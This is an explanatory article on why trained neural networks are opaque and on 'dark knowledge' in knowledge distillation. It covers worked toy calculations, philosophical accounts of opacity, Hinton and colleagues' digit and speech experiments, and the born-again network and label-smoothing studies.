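# Dark knowledge in neural networks and why learned representations make AI systems opaque

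## What a neural network stores and what it means to call it opaque

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights by working through examples, and the trained function can then sort images, predict the next word of a text or estimate the risk of a loan. Dark knowledge is the information in a trained network's outputs beyond its top-ranked answer, mainly the relative probabilities of wrong answers. A second network can learn from this information. Opacity is the difficulty people have in knowing how a network reaches its outputs, even when they can inspect every weight. Both dark knowledge and opacity arise from what the network learns in training, which is stored in its weights.

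### One image through a small classifier

A classifier assigns its input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort two-by-two-pixel pictures into three shapes: a bar down the left side, a bar along the top, and a diagonal from top left to bottom right. A bright pixel counts as 1 and a dark one as 0. If we list the top row first, the left bar is (1, 0, 1, 0), the top bar is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the diagonal is (1, 0, 0, 1).

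The pixels feed two units, or neurons, in a middle layer. Engineers call this layer hidden because its numbers are neither the input nor the output. Each unit multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Suppose unit A has the weights 0, −1, 2 and 1, and unit B has 0, 2, −1 and 1. For the left bar, A's total is 2 and B's is −1, so their activations are 2 and 0.

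The output layer has one unit per class, and each forms a weighted sum of the two activations, here written a and b. These sums are the logits, the raw scores for each answer:

- left bar: 2a − b
- top bar: 2b − a
- diagonal: a + b

The left-bar picture gets the logits 4, −2 and 2. The last step, softmax, turns these into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all three. This gives 0.879 for the left bar, 0.002 for the top bar and 0.119 for the diagonal. The most probable answer, the left bar, is correct, and the unequal probabilities of the two wrong answers are a small example of dark knowledge.

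Larger networks repeat the same operation. Layer k computes hₖ = g(Wₖhₖ₋₁), where h₀ is the input, Wₖ is the table of weights leading into the layer, and g is the activation function, which here sets negative totals to zero.

The weights above are hand-picked for the example. A real network usually starts with random weights, and training adjusts them to reduce a loss function, which measures error. For a classifier, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The diagonal picture produces activations of 1 and 1, logits of 1, 1 and 2, and a probability of 0.576 for "diagonal", so the loss is 0.55. The next step is to calculate the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. For the weight from unit A to the diagonal output, the slope is the predicted probability minus the target, times A's activation: (0.576 − 1) × 1 = −0.424. A negative slope means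 that a larger weight would reduce the loss, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises from 1 to about 1.04. The training algorithm, called gradient descent, finds the slopes for all fourteen weights by working backwards from the output (backpropagation), adjusts the weights together and moves on to the next example.

### What the hidden units represent

Before training a network, people choose the number of layers and units, the activation function, the loss, the step size and the data. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe training as a search through all the networks that share one such design and differ only in their weights. Nobody decides during this search what a particular unit should respond to. The loss doesn't determine this either, because swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with all their weights,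 leaves every output unchanged, and so leaves the loss unchanged.

The program code does not help either, because the same few lines that run the small classifier could sort something else if the weights were different. According to *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma* (2020), on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), the main difference between deep learning systems and traditional software is that a deep learning system's operating logic is not in its code.

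A representation is a pattern of activations by which a network encodes something about its input, and a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. In the example, the pattern (2, 0) encodes the left bar, (0, 2) the top bar and (1, 1) the diagonal. The network encodes the diagonal by making both units moderately active at once, so no single unit stands for it. Each unit also helps encode two of the shapes. Such a representation is called distributed. In a local representation, each element stands for one thing, just as each coefficient in a linear regression belongs to a named variable. Some researchers suspect that large networks also store more features than they have neurons, a hypothesis called superposition.

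The word "representation" can suggest more than the evidence supports. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, separates a functional sense, in which an activation pattern counts as a representation because of its effect on behaviour, from a relational sense, in which part of a model stands for part of the world. Networks clearly have representations in the functional sense. In the relational sense, the input and output layers represent things in the world, but Duede sees no good general reason to think that individual hidden units and weights do, and compares networks to highly idealised scientific models. Particular units may still have a clear meaning, but researchers would have to establish this case by case. Philosophers still debate the general question (*Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation*, 2026).

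### Opacity that survives full access

A person can fail to understand a system for reasons that have little to do with its representations. A company may keep its model secret, or the person may lack the technical skill to read it. In an influential 2016 analysis, Jenna Burrell distinguished these causes from an opacity that remains even for an expert with full access to the system. Burrell attributed this opacity to a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematical optimisation and human-scale reasoning. Disclosure remedies secrecy, and education remedies lack of skill, but neither removes the mismatch. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), Creel therefore sets the first two causes aside and deals only with opacity that troubles skilled makers and users.

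The standard definition of opacity comes from work on computer simulation. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on understanding or justifying the result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible. Which elements are relevant can vary between people. For example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step spelled out that another finds too trivial to mention.

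On this definition, opacity is a relation between a system and a person. The same network can be opaque to a loan applicant and less so to a researcher, and better tools can make it less opaque to the researcher next year even if its weights stay the same. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out, however, that the word sometimes refers to a property of the system and sometimes to the situation of the people who deal with it. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, observes that accounts that follow Humphreys usually attribute opacity to the limits of the knower.

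Humphreys explained the opacity of simulations partly by their speed. Creel attributes it instead to the number of steps and the way they interact. Speed cannot be the cause, Creel argues, because even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet is easy to check afterwards from a log.

With neural networks, Humphreys turned from the process to its content. The term "representational opacity" appears in the title of *Big Data, Thick Mediation, and Representational Opacity* (Alvarado and Humphreys, 2017), and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) explains what Humphreys came to mean by it. The content of a network's representations is implicit, so people have to infer it from the activations, often without knowing how. It is also distributed over many units and may match no concept for which people have a word.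 Alvarado and Humphreys ask whether some of it is permanently unknowable, a question the definition leaves open.

### What published weights make transparent

Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency, and a person can have any one of them without the others. The table applies them to a network whose developer has published the weights.

| Level | What a person knows | With published weights |
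|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm leads from input to output | People know the training algorithm but not the learned one |
| Structural | How the code carries out that algorithm | Disputed: anyone can trace each activation, but not what it contributes |
| Run | What happened in a particular run, including hardware and data | Available for a run on one's own machine, but not for the training run without its data and records |

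The run level matters because some faults can't be seen at the other two levels. Creel's examples include cosmic rays that flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and reoffending risk scores based on arrest records. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, the bias is in the data, and reading the code won't reveal it.

Creel and Duede disagree about whether neural networks are structurally transparent. Creel grants that, at least in smaller networks, a person with the weights can follow every neuron's response to a new image and so knows, in a sense, how the code realises the algorithm. Duede denies that deep networks are structurally transparent, because it remains unclear whether or how the weights implement any high-level rules. They differ mostly over what should count as structural transparency. Someone who does not know which algorithm a network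 has learned can hardly know how the weights carry it out, however many activations they trace. Creel and Duede agree that functional transparency is missing, because the learned algorithm is unknown.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, explain opacity by comparing a computer-assisted proof with a hypothetical neural network. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the Four Color Theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. A computer spent more than a month working through 1,834 cases, and no human can check the whole proof by hand. But Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which case the computer was on and what it was doing, because it followed a procedure they might have followed themselves. Suppose instead that a mathematician trains a network to judge whether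 a graph is four-colourable, and it has never made a mistake. The mathematician can say which graph the network is processing but not how it reaches its verdict. Duede and Davey attribute this opacity only to the trained model, since the training procedure is transparent enough for students in a first course to program.

### Not knowing what, and not knowing how

The philosopher Florian Boge argued in 2022 that opacity in deep learning has two dimensions. People may not know how a network learns and works, and they may not know what it has learned, meaning which properties of the data account for its success. Researchers can make progress on one without making progress on the other. For example, if accuracy collapses when they remove one property from the data, they have found out something about what the network learned without examining its internal workings. Researchers who track the layers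 while a network trains on meaningless patterns of dots may find out how training proceeds but nothing about the world.

Stein and Raidl make a related distinction between prediction opacity and learning opacity. Prediction opacity is ignorance of the real-world patterns that the learned function encodes. Learning opacity is a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of the effects that appear along the way. One such effect is benign overfitting, in which a network fits even the noise in its training examples and still does well on new ones, contrary to what older theory would suggest. Stein and Raidl attribute learning opacity to three properties that training shares with complex systems such as those studied in the natural sciences: sensitivity to the starting weights, feedback within gradient descent, and sensitivity to the training data. Removing these properties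 would change how networks learn, so they conclude that some opacity may be irreducible.

That conclusion does not carry over to the finished network, whose weights no longer change. A person could work out what a fixed function does without a theory of how training produced it, though Stein and Raidl expect that progress on learning would help with prediction too. Knowing which patterns a network encodes, or how it acquired them, is also different from knowing the steps by which its fixed weights turn those patterns into an answer. Those steps are the learned algorithm that Creel finds missing. Someone might know that a classifier relies on a certain property of an image without knowing how the classifier detects that property.

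### The reply that nothing is hidden

Some philosophers object to calling neural networks black boxes. Chirimuuta considers the phrase wrong if taken literally, because builders know many features of a network's architecture and workings. Duede, despite the doubts about hidden units, calls a network's mathematical particulars fully transparent and open to direct inspection. This is correct, since the small classifier's fourteen weights determine its answer to every possible picture, and the same holds for a network with billions of weights.

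But a list of weights directly gives a reader only a way to compute the network's output for a given input. It doesn't show which other inputs the network treats alike, or where it will go wrong. In the small classifier, a reader can work this out. Both hidden units give the top-left pixel a weight of 0, so the network ignores that pixel and classifies a single bright dot at the bottom left as a left bar with the same probability, 0.879, as an actual left bar. Nobody can find such facts by reading billions of weights. Creel argues that tracing one input is not enough either, because a system may have one path that is easy to follow, such as one that ends immediately in an error message, and be impenetrable everywhere else.

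Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a similar problem. A computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water would produce a huge amount of tape, and it is hard to see how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Physicists already had those concepts, whereas people who study a trained network often have to work out which concepts to look for.

How much opacity matters depends on the purpose. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) starts from the puzzle that philosophers are pessimistic about opaque models while scientists keep making discoveries with them. Ratti's answer is that opacity obstructs some goals but not others. In cancer genomics, a network too complex to translate into biological mechanisms is of little use for explaining a tumour, but it can still sort tumours into types, and researchers can compare its classes with clinical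 and laboratory measures. Emily Sullivan also argues that scientists can gain understanding from opaque models. In mathematics, Duede and Davey accept that people can know a theorem without knowing how an opaque network found the proof, if the network writes out the proof and a transparent program checks it.

These replies succeed where there is a check that does not depend on the network, and a proof-checker is about the best such check. Accuracy tests are often weaker. Ratti describes networks that classify medical images as cancerous using non-medical information encoded in the images by mistake. If the test images contain the same information, the network will pass the test.

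## The digit classifier that had never seen a 3

The term "dark knowledge" comes from a 2014 talk about copying what one network has learned into another. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google had trained a small network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger one that recognised handwritten digits. In one run they withheld every image of a 3 from the small network, but it still recognised most of the 3s in the test. It could do this because the larger network's probabilities for the other digits carried information about 3s.

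In the slides for their talk *Dark knowledge*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean use the term for what the outputs of a group of networks reveal after a simple operation evens them out. Hinton chose the name by analogy with dark matter, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*. Their later paper, *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), describes the same method in more detail but never uses the phrase. One conference rejected the paper, and they presented it at a workshop. By 2025 it had more than 25,000 citations.

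### Model compression before 2014

Hinton and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation needed to run ensembles. An ensemble is a group of networks that answer together, usually by averaging their predictions. Networks that start from different random weights make partly different mistakes, so the average tends to be more accurate than any single member. But running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as running one. Their 2015 paper compares the problem to the life of insects, many of which have one form for feeding and another for travelling and reproducing. Similarly, a large ensemble could extract the patterns from the data, and a small network could then serve the users.

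The idea dates back to at least 2000, when *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers* proposed training one network to imitate an ensemble to save storage. In 2006 Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published a method called model compression, which Hinton and colleagues credit as an earlier version of their own strategy. Ba and Caruana (2014) explain the method in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* Researchers pass unlabelled examples through the large model, record its scores, and train a small model to reproduce them. The small model never uses the original labels. In the 2006 work, the small networks had a thousand times fewer weights than the ensembles they imitated and were often just as accurate.

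Ba and Caruana used the method to test whether deep networks need their many layers. They trained a network with a single hidden layer of 8,000 units to identify speech sounds in TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech. When it learned from the original labels, its error rate was 23.1%. Another network with one hidden layer and a similar number of weights, about 12 million, learned from scores produced by nine deep networks and had an error rate of 21.6%. That was slightly better than the 21.9% of a network of similar size with three hidden layers. So a shallow network could represent a more accurate function than training on the labels had produced.

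### Knowledge as a mapping

People tend to equate a network's knowledge with its weights. Hinton and colleagues suspected that this habit had held back research on compression, because it obscures how a model could change form and keep its knowledge. They proposed a more abstract view, in which the knowledge is the learned mapping from inputs to outputs. On this view, a small network that produces the same outputs as a large one for the same inputs has the same knowledge, whatever its weights.

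The outputs here are the probabilities of all the classes, not just the top answer. In the paper's example, a network given a picture of a BMW may assign only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but still many times more than it assigns to "carrot". The usual training loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is the same whether the remaining probability goes to "garbage truck" or "carrot". The difference arises because the network calculates every logit from the same hidden activations, so a picture that shares wheels and windows with pictures of trucks tends to raise the truck logit at least a little. The ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers therefore show which things the network treats as alike, and so how it generalises.

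Hinton and colleagues also used these similarities directly. They took the 15,000 labels from Google's internal collection of 100 million images and grouped those that a network often gave high probabilities to for the same image. They did not use the images' true labels to form the groups. One group contained "bridge", "cable-stayed bridge", "suspension bridge", "viaduct" and "chimney".

Defining a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs leaves out the steps the network takes to compute those outputs. Those steps are the algorithm it has learned, and people call a network opaque because they don't know that algorithm. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. So a small network can acquire all of a large one's knowledge, in Hinton's sense, without anyone finding out how either of them works.

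### What temperature does

Distillation trains one network, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. An ordinary training label is a hard target, which gives the correct answer probability 1 and every other answer 0. A soft target is the teacher's full set of probabilities.

The difficulty with soft targets is that a good teacher is usually very confident. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 the figures are the other way round. This says which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but numbers so close to zero have almost no effect on the student's loss. Hinton and colleagues solved the problem with a temperature T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

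qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit for answer i and qᵢ is its probability. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The 2014 talk illustrates this with a picture of a dog. The last column below shows the probabilities at a temperature of 5.

| Answer | Hard target | Teacher at T = 1 | Teacher at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
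| Dog | 1 | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Cat | 0 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| Cow | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.037 |
| Car | 0 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.009 |

Dividing the logits by 5 amounts to taking the fifth root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The fifth roots are 0.979, 0.631, 0.063 and 0.016, with a total of 1.689, and 0.979 divided by 1.689 is 0.58. (The slide itself gives softened values of 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.005, which Quanta Magazine repeats as a model's output. They add up to only 0.555, so they can only be a rough illustration.)

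The higher temperature changes how much each answer counts in training. It adds no information, since the order of the answers stays the same and anyone who knows the temperature can calculate the original probabilities from the softened ones. Suppose a student copies the teacher perfectly, except that it rates a cow as no more likely than a car. At a temperature of 1, this mistake adds about 0.000006 to the student's loss, and gradient descent will hardly correct it. At a temperature of 5, it adds about 0.023, nearly four thousand times as much. The temperature can also be too high, because all the probabilities approach the same value as it rises, here 0.25.

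### The loss and its high-temperature limit

The student learns from both kinds of target. Its loss is a weighted average of two cross-entropies, where the cross-entropy between a target p and a prediction q is C(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ:

loss = (1 − w) · T² · C(p, q at temperature T) + w · C(y, q at temperature 1)

In this formula, p is the teacher's soft target at temperature T, y is the hard target, and w is the weight on the hard target. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the hard targets than on the soft ones. They kept the hard targets because a small student usually can't match the soft ones exactly, and it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

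The factor T² keeps the two parts in balance when the temperature changes. Without it, the slope of the soft part with respect to the student's logit zᵢ is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. The division by T appears because the softmax divides the logit by T. The difference qᵢ − pᵢ also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T as both sets of probabilities flatten out. The slope therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T², so raising the temperature from 10 to 20 would cut the influence of the soft targets to about a quarter.

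The same slope shows how distillation relates to Caruana's method, which trains the student on the teacher's logits rather than its probabilities. Let vᵢ be the teacher's logits and N the number of answers. If T is large compared with the logits, then exp(zᵢ/T) is close to 1 + zᵢ/T. Suppose also that the logits for each example average zero, for both networks. The sum in the softmax is then approximately N, and the probabilities become

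qᵢ ≈ 1/N + zᵢ/(NT) and pᵢ ≈ 1/N + vᵢ/(NT)

Subtracting one from the other and dividing by T gives a slope of

(zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²)

Apart from the constant 1/(NT²), this is the slope of ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², half the squared difference between the two logits. At high temperatures, distillation therefore amounts to matching logits, and model compression is a special case of distillation. For the dog picture, a temperature of 5 is too low for the approximation to be accurate. At 100, the approximation gives "dog" a probability of 0.273, which matches the exact value to three decimal places.

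The assumption about the average matters because converting logits to probabilities discards information about their average. Ba and Caruana point out that logits of 10, 20 and 30 produce exactly the same probabilities as logits of −10, 0 and 10, although the teacher evidently treated the two cases differently. A student trained on raw logits can learn this difference, but one trained on soft targets can't at any temperature, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged.

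Lower temperatures have the advantage of giving little weight to answers with very negative logits, which ordinary training hardly constrains and which may be mostly noise. But those logits may also contain useful knowledge, so Hinton and colleagues compared temperatures by experiment. When the digit student had 300 or more units in each of its two hidden layers, every temperature above 8 worked about equally well. With only 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best, which suggests that a very small student does better to ignore the most negative logits.

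### The digit experiments

The digits came from MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images that researchers have long used as a first test of new methods. The teacher had two hidden layers of 1,200 units each. Hinton and colleagues trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off units at each step, and shifted the training images by up to two pixels so that it would learn to ignore small changes in position. The teacher made 67 errors on the test images.

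A smaller network, with two hidden layers of 800 units and none of these aids, made 146 errors. When it was also trained to match the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made 74. The soft targets removed about nine-tenths of the gap in errors between the two networks. Among other things, they transferred the teacher's tolerance of small shifts, even though the student's training images contained no shifted digits.

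A teacher can be the same size as its student. In another experiment from the talk, ten networks of the same size averaged 158 errors when they trained separately. They averaged 126 when each also had to match the average prediction of all ten during training.

Hinton and colleagues then removed all the 3s from the transfer set, the images on which the student learns from the teacher. The teacher had trained on 3s as usual. The student made 206 errors on the full test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 images of a 3. It got about 87% of the 3s right without having trained on any.

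Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student's bias for 3 was far too low. Each output unit has a bias, a constant that the network adds to the logit whatever the image. Training had pushed down the bias for 3 because the correct answer in the transfer set was never 3. Hinton and colleagues raised it by 3.5, which multiplies the odds of a 3 against any other digit by about 33. The student then missed only 14 of the 3s, which gives the paper's best-known figure, 98.6% of 3s correct. Errors on the other nine digits rose from 73 to 95.

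The 98.6% figure needs a qualification, because Hinton and colleagues chose the bias adjustment of 3.5 to give the best overall result on the test set. A strict test would have kept those images out of every choice about the network. But raising the bias makes the answer 3 more likely for every image, so it can't help distinguish 3s from other digits. The student must have learned to do that from the soft targets. The qualification doesn't apply to the 87% it reached before the adjustment.

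A more extreme run used a transfer set of only 7s and 8s. The student got 47.3% of the test images wrong, but this fell to 13.2% when Hinton and colleagues lowered the biases for 7 and 8 by 7.6, again the value that gave the best results on the test set. Since 7s and 8s make up about a fifth of the test images, the student must have recognised at least four in ten images of digits it had never seen, even before the correction.

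### Three per cent of the speech data

Classifying digits is an easy task, but the 2015 paper also reports experiments on a slightly outdated version of the speech model in Android voice search. The model had 85 million weights and assigned each short slice of sound, called a frame, to one of 14,000 classes that represent parts of speech sounds. After training on about 2,000 hours of English, it classified 58.9% of test frames correctly. An ensemble of ten such models reached 61.1%, and a single model distilled from the ensemble reached 60.8%.

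Hinton and colleagues then trained a new model on only 3% of the data. With hard targets, its accuracy on test frames peaked at 44.5% and then fell sharply, while its accuracy on the training frames was 67.3%. It was overfitting, or learning details of its training examples that do not hold for others. With soft targets from the model trained on all the data, the new model settled at 57.0% on the test frames without early stopping. This result still depended on the full dataset, because the teacher had learned from all of it and its soft targets passed on regularities that the student could not have found in its own small share.

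### How a student can learn a class it never saw

A student trained only on hard targets, with no 3s in its training set, always gets a target of 0 for that class, so it learns never to answer 3. Soft targets give each image of another digit a probability for 3 that varies from image to image. A 2 with a rounded base might get a higher value than a 2 with a flat one. From many such differences, the student can learn which strokes make a 3 more likely, and an actual 3 has many of those strokes.

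The small shape classifier from the first section illustrates the mechanism. With that network as the teacher, suppose a student has the same two hidden units but must learn the output weights by training only on the left bar and the top bar. The left bar produces activations of 2 and 0, and the teacher's logit for "diagonal" is 2, so the student must set the weight from unit A to the diagonal output to 1 to match it. The top bar produces activations of 0 and 2 and the same diagonal logit, so the weight from unit B must also be 1. When the other weights match too, the student has the teacher's whole output layer. When it is given a diagonal for the first time, it assigns "diagonal" a probability of 0.576, just as the teacher does.

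*Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation* (Phuong and Lampert, 2019) proves a general result of this kind for linear classifiers, which have no hidden layer and choose between two classes by a weighted sum of the inputs. A hard target reveals only whether the teacher's sum is positive or negative, while a soft target reveals its exact value and so gives the student one equation for the teacher's weights. With d inputs there are d unknown weights, and a student with at least d examples almost surely recovers them all. With fewer examples, it learns the part of the weights that those examples determine. The argument doesn't require the examples to come from both classes.

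Soft targets also help linear students learn faster. *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) summarises existing results showing that, under favourable conditions, the excess error of a linear or deep linear student can fall in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. Four times as many examples would then cut the excess error to a quarter instead of a half.

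The digit student is nonlinear, and no such theorem guarantees its success. It had to learn its own hidden units as well as its output weights. Its low bias for 3 also suggests that it did not recover the teacher's function exactly, since an exact copy would have needed no correction. But it learned from more than 50,000 images of the other nine digits, each labeled with ten probabilities, and those were evidently enough for a good approximation.

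Sucholutsky and Schonlau (2020), in *'Less Than One'-Shot Learning*, asked how few soft-labelled examples could teach a given number of classes. They compare the task to teaching an alien zoologist about unicorns with a photo of a horse, a photo of a rhinoceros and the remark that a unicorn is something in between. Their simplest case has three classes and only two training points, 3 units apart. The first point has the soft label (0.6, 0.4, 0) and the second (0, 0.4, 0.6). To classify a new point, the method divides each label by its point's distance from the new point, adds the results and picks the class with the largest total. Halfway between the points the totals are 0.4, 0.53 and 0.4, so the middle class wins, even though it isn't the top class in either label. Each class gets one unit of the line between the points. Sucholutsky and Schonlau prove that two points can separate any finite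 number of classes in this way. The proof shows how much information soft labels can carry, but it doesn't establish how much a trained teacher's labels contain, because they designed their labels for the purpose.

Likeness between classes, such as the curves that 2s, 3s and 8s share, probably matters for digits, but a student can learn from soft labels without it. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on random inputs with randomly assigned labels, so the classes had nothing in common and the teachers could only memorise. They then trained students on the soft labels for part of the data and tested them on the rest, which the teachers had memorised but the students had never seen. One set of experiments used 100 classes, with a single hidden layer of 500 units in both teacher and student.

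Two of these experiments closely parallel the missing 3. In the first, Behrens and Zdeborová removed every example of one class from the student's training data but left that class's probabilities in the soft labels of the remaining examples. The student still did well on unseen examples of the missing class. In the second, they kept the examples of the class but set its probability to zero in the soft labels of all the other classes. Accuracy on that class dropped severely, while accuracy on the rest stayed almost normal. The student had got much of its information about the class from examples of other classes.

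This information is about the teacher's function, not about resemblance between things in the world, because the data are random. The soft labels determine that function as the equations do in the linear case. The result comes from artificial data and a student with the same design as its teacher, so it may not fully apply to a digit student that is smaller than its teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová say it is still unclear exactly what the dark knowledge in soft labels is and how to measure it. Other researchers have approached this question by shuffling or corrupting the labels.

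### The strict meaning and the loose one

In the strict sense, dark knowledge is mainly the relative probabilities of wrong answers. It is called dark because these numbers are so small that they are easy to overlook, though they are not especially hard to understand. One slide from the 2014 talk shows the softened outputs for several handwritten 2s with comments beside them, for example that one 2 looks like a 1 and not much else. This definition may be slightly too narrow, since a later student model for digits learned from teacher outputs that did not stand for any digit, but the information was still in the outputs.

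People can even use dark knowledge to make a network less opaque. *Interpreting Deep Classifier by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge* (2018) uses the term in its strict sense and introduces DarkSight, a tool that draws each example as a point on a low-dimensional map. DarkSight trains the points' positions together with a simple classifier that takes them as input, until the simple classifier reproduces all the original network's probabilities. The tool is meant to let people judge a classifier's predictions before using the classifier.

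Other writers use the term much more loosely. In the title of KDnuggets' *Dark Knowledge Distilled from Neural Network* (2015), it means whatever distillation transfers. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) defines dark knowledge even more broadly, as knowledge unknown to humans or to machines. One of its examples is protein structure, which long puzzled people and which neural networks can now help predict. The definition also covers things that people know and machines don't, and no teacher network could pass those on.

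The protein example is better described as a case of opacity, because people don't know how the network works internally. Its dark knowledge in the strict sense would be the probabilities it gives to alternative answers, which anyone who runs the network can print out. Quanta Magazine also blurs the distinction between outputs and internal workings when it describes distillation as requiring access to the teacher's innards. The 2015 method needs the teacher's output scores for every class, which a company may well keep private, but it doesn't use the teacher's weights or hidden activations.

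The digit student could not have copied the teacher's weights, because its layers are smaller and so its tables of weights have different dimensions. It had to learn its own weights that produce similar outputs. Hinton and colleagues could read the soft targets for any image and correct the student's answers by changing a single bias, but they could do both without knowing what its 1,600 hidden units detect in a 3.

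## Experiments with shuffled and faulty soft targets

Hinton and colleagues thought that soft targets help because they show which classes the teacher treats as alike. The student that recognised 3s without having seen one supports this explanation when a class is missing from the training data. In most uses of distillation, however, the student trains on examples of every class, and soft targets still raise its accuracy. That gain could have other causes, such as softer targets keeping the student from becoming overconfident. *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) tested the similarity explanation by shuffling the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes.

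### Born-again networks

Furlanello and colleagues gave each student the same design as its teacher, so that differences in size could not affect the results. They used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and four versions of an image network called DenseNet. They trained each teacher on hard targets, then started a student from new random weights and trained it only on the teacher's soft targets. All four students, which they called born-again networks, made fewer errors than their teachers.

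Two other conditions removed part of the information. In the shuffled condition, the teacher's highest probability stayed in place and the others moved at random among the remaining classes. If the teacher gave a picture of an otter a 0.08 probability of being a beaver, that 0.08 might move to "bus". The student could still learn how confident the teacher was and how unevenly it spread the rest of the probability, but not which classes resembled an otter. In the weighting condition, the student trained on hard targets, and the teacher's highest probability only set how much each picture counted in training. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that each network got wrong.

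| Weights in the network | Teacher | Student, full soft targets | Student, shuffled | Student, confidence weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 million | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| 16.1 million | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| 22.4 million | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| 50.4 million | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

On average, full soft targets cut the error rate by 0.99 points and shuffled ones by 0.38, so about two-fifths of the gain remained after shuffling. Confidence weights cut it by only 0.11. Furlanello and colleagues write that the weights helped three of the four networks, but their figures show that two improved, one stayed the same and one got worse.

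These differences are small compared with the effect of chance. A second student of the smallest teacher, differing only in its random starting weights, had an error rate of 17.61%, compared with 16.95% for the first. That gap is larger than any gain from shuffled targets. The overall pattern is more convincing than the individual figures. All four students trained on shuffled targets beat their teachers, but did worse than both students trained on intact targets. It therefore matters which wrong classes get the probability, but soft targets also help for some other reason.

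The weighting condition tested one possible explanation, that soft targets help mainly by giving pictures less influence on training when the teacher is less confident about them. The slope of the loss is the student's probability minus the target. If the student gives the correct class 0.5, a hard target therefore produces a slope of −0.5 for every picture. A soft target of 0.95 produces −0.45, and one of 0.6 produces only −0.1, which changes the student less. If this explanation were right, the weights alone should have produced most of the gain. They produced little of it, possibly because the teachers classified practically all their training pictures correctly. Such teachers are probably confident about most of those pictures, which would make the weights nearly equal.

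### Poor teachers and label smoothing

Another candidate is regularization, which means any change to training that discourages overfitting. Label smoothing, a common form, takes a small share α of the probability from the hard target and divides it equally among all K classes, so the correct class gets 1 − α + α/K and every other class gets α/K. With ten classes and α = 0.1, these are 0.91 and 0.01. With a hard target, raising the correct class's logit always lowers the loss. With this smoothed target, the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln 91, or about 4.5, and a larger gap raises the loss.

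Yuan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization*, pointed out that label smoothing and distillation have losses of the same form. With C for cross-entropy, y for the hard target and q for the student's probabilities, the loss for label smoothing is

(1 − α) · C(y, q) + α · C(u, q)

where u gives every class the same probability. Replacing u with the teacher's soft target gives the distillation loss, apart from the temperature. Yuan and colleagues therefore describe distillation as label smoothing with a learned distribution. The shared form doesn't settle the matter, though, since it leaves open how much the choice of distribution affects the student.

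To address that question, they trained MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, on CIFAR-100. With hard targets, it classified 68.38% of test pictures correctly. They then added soft targets from several sources, including ResNet-18, a larger, 18-layer network from the widely used ResNet family.

| Source of the soft targets | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Fully trained ResNet-18 | 2.67 |
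| ResNet-18 after one pass through the data, 15.48% accurate | 2.27 |
| Hand-made targets without class similarities | 2.50 |
| Ordinary label smoothing | 0.94 |

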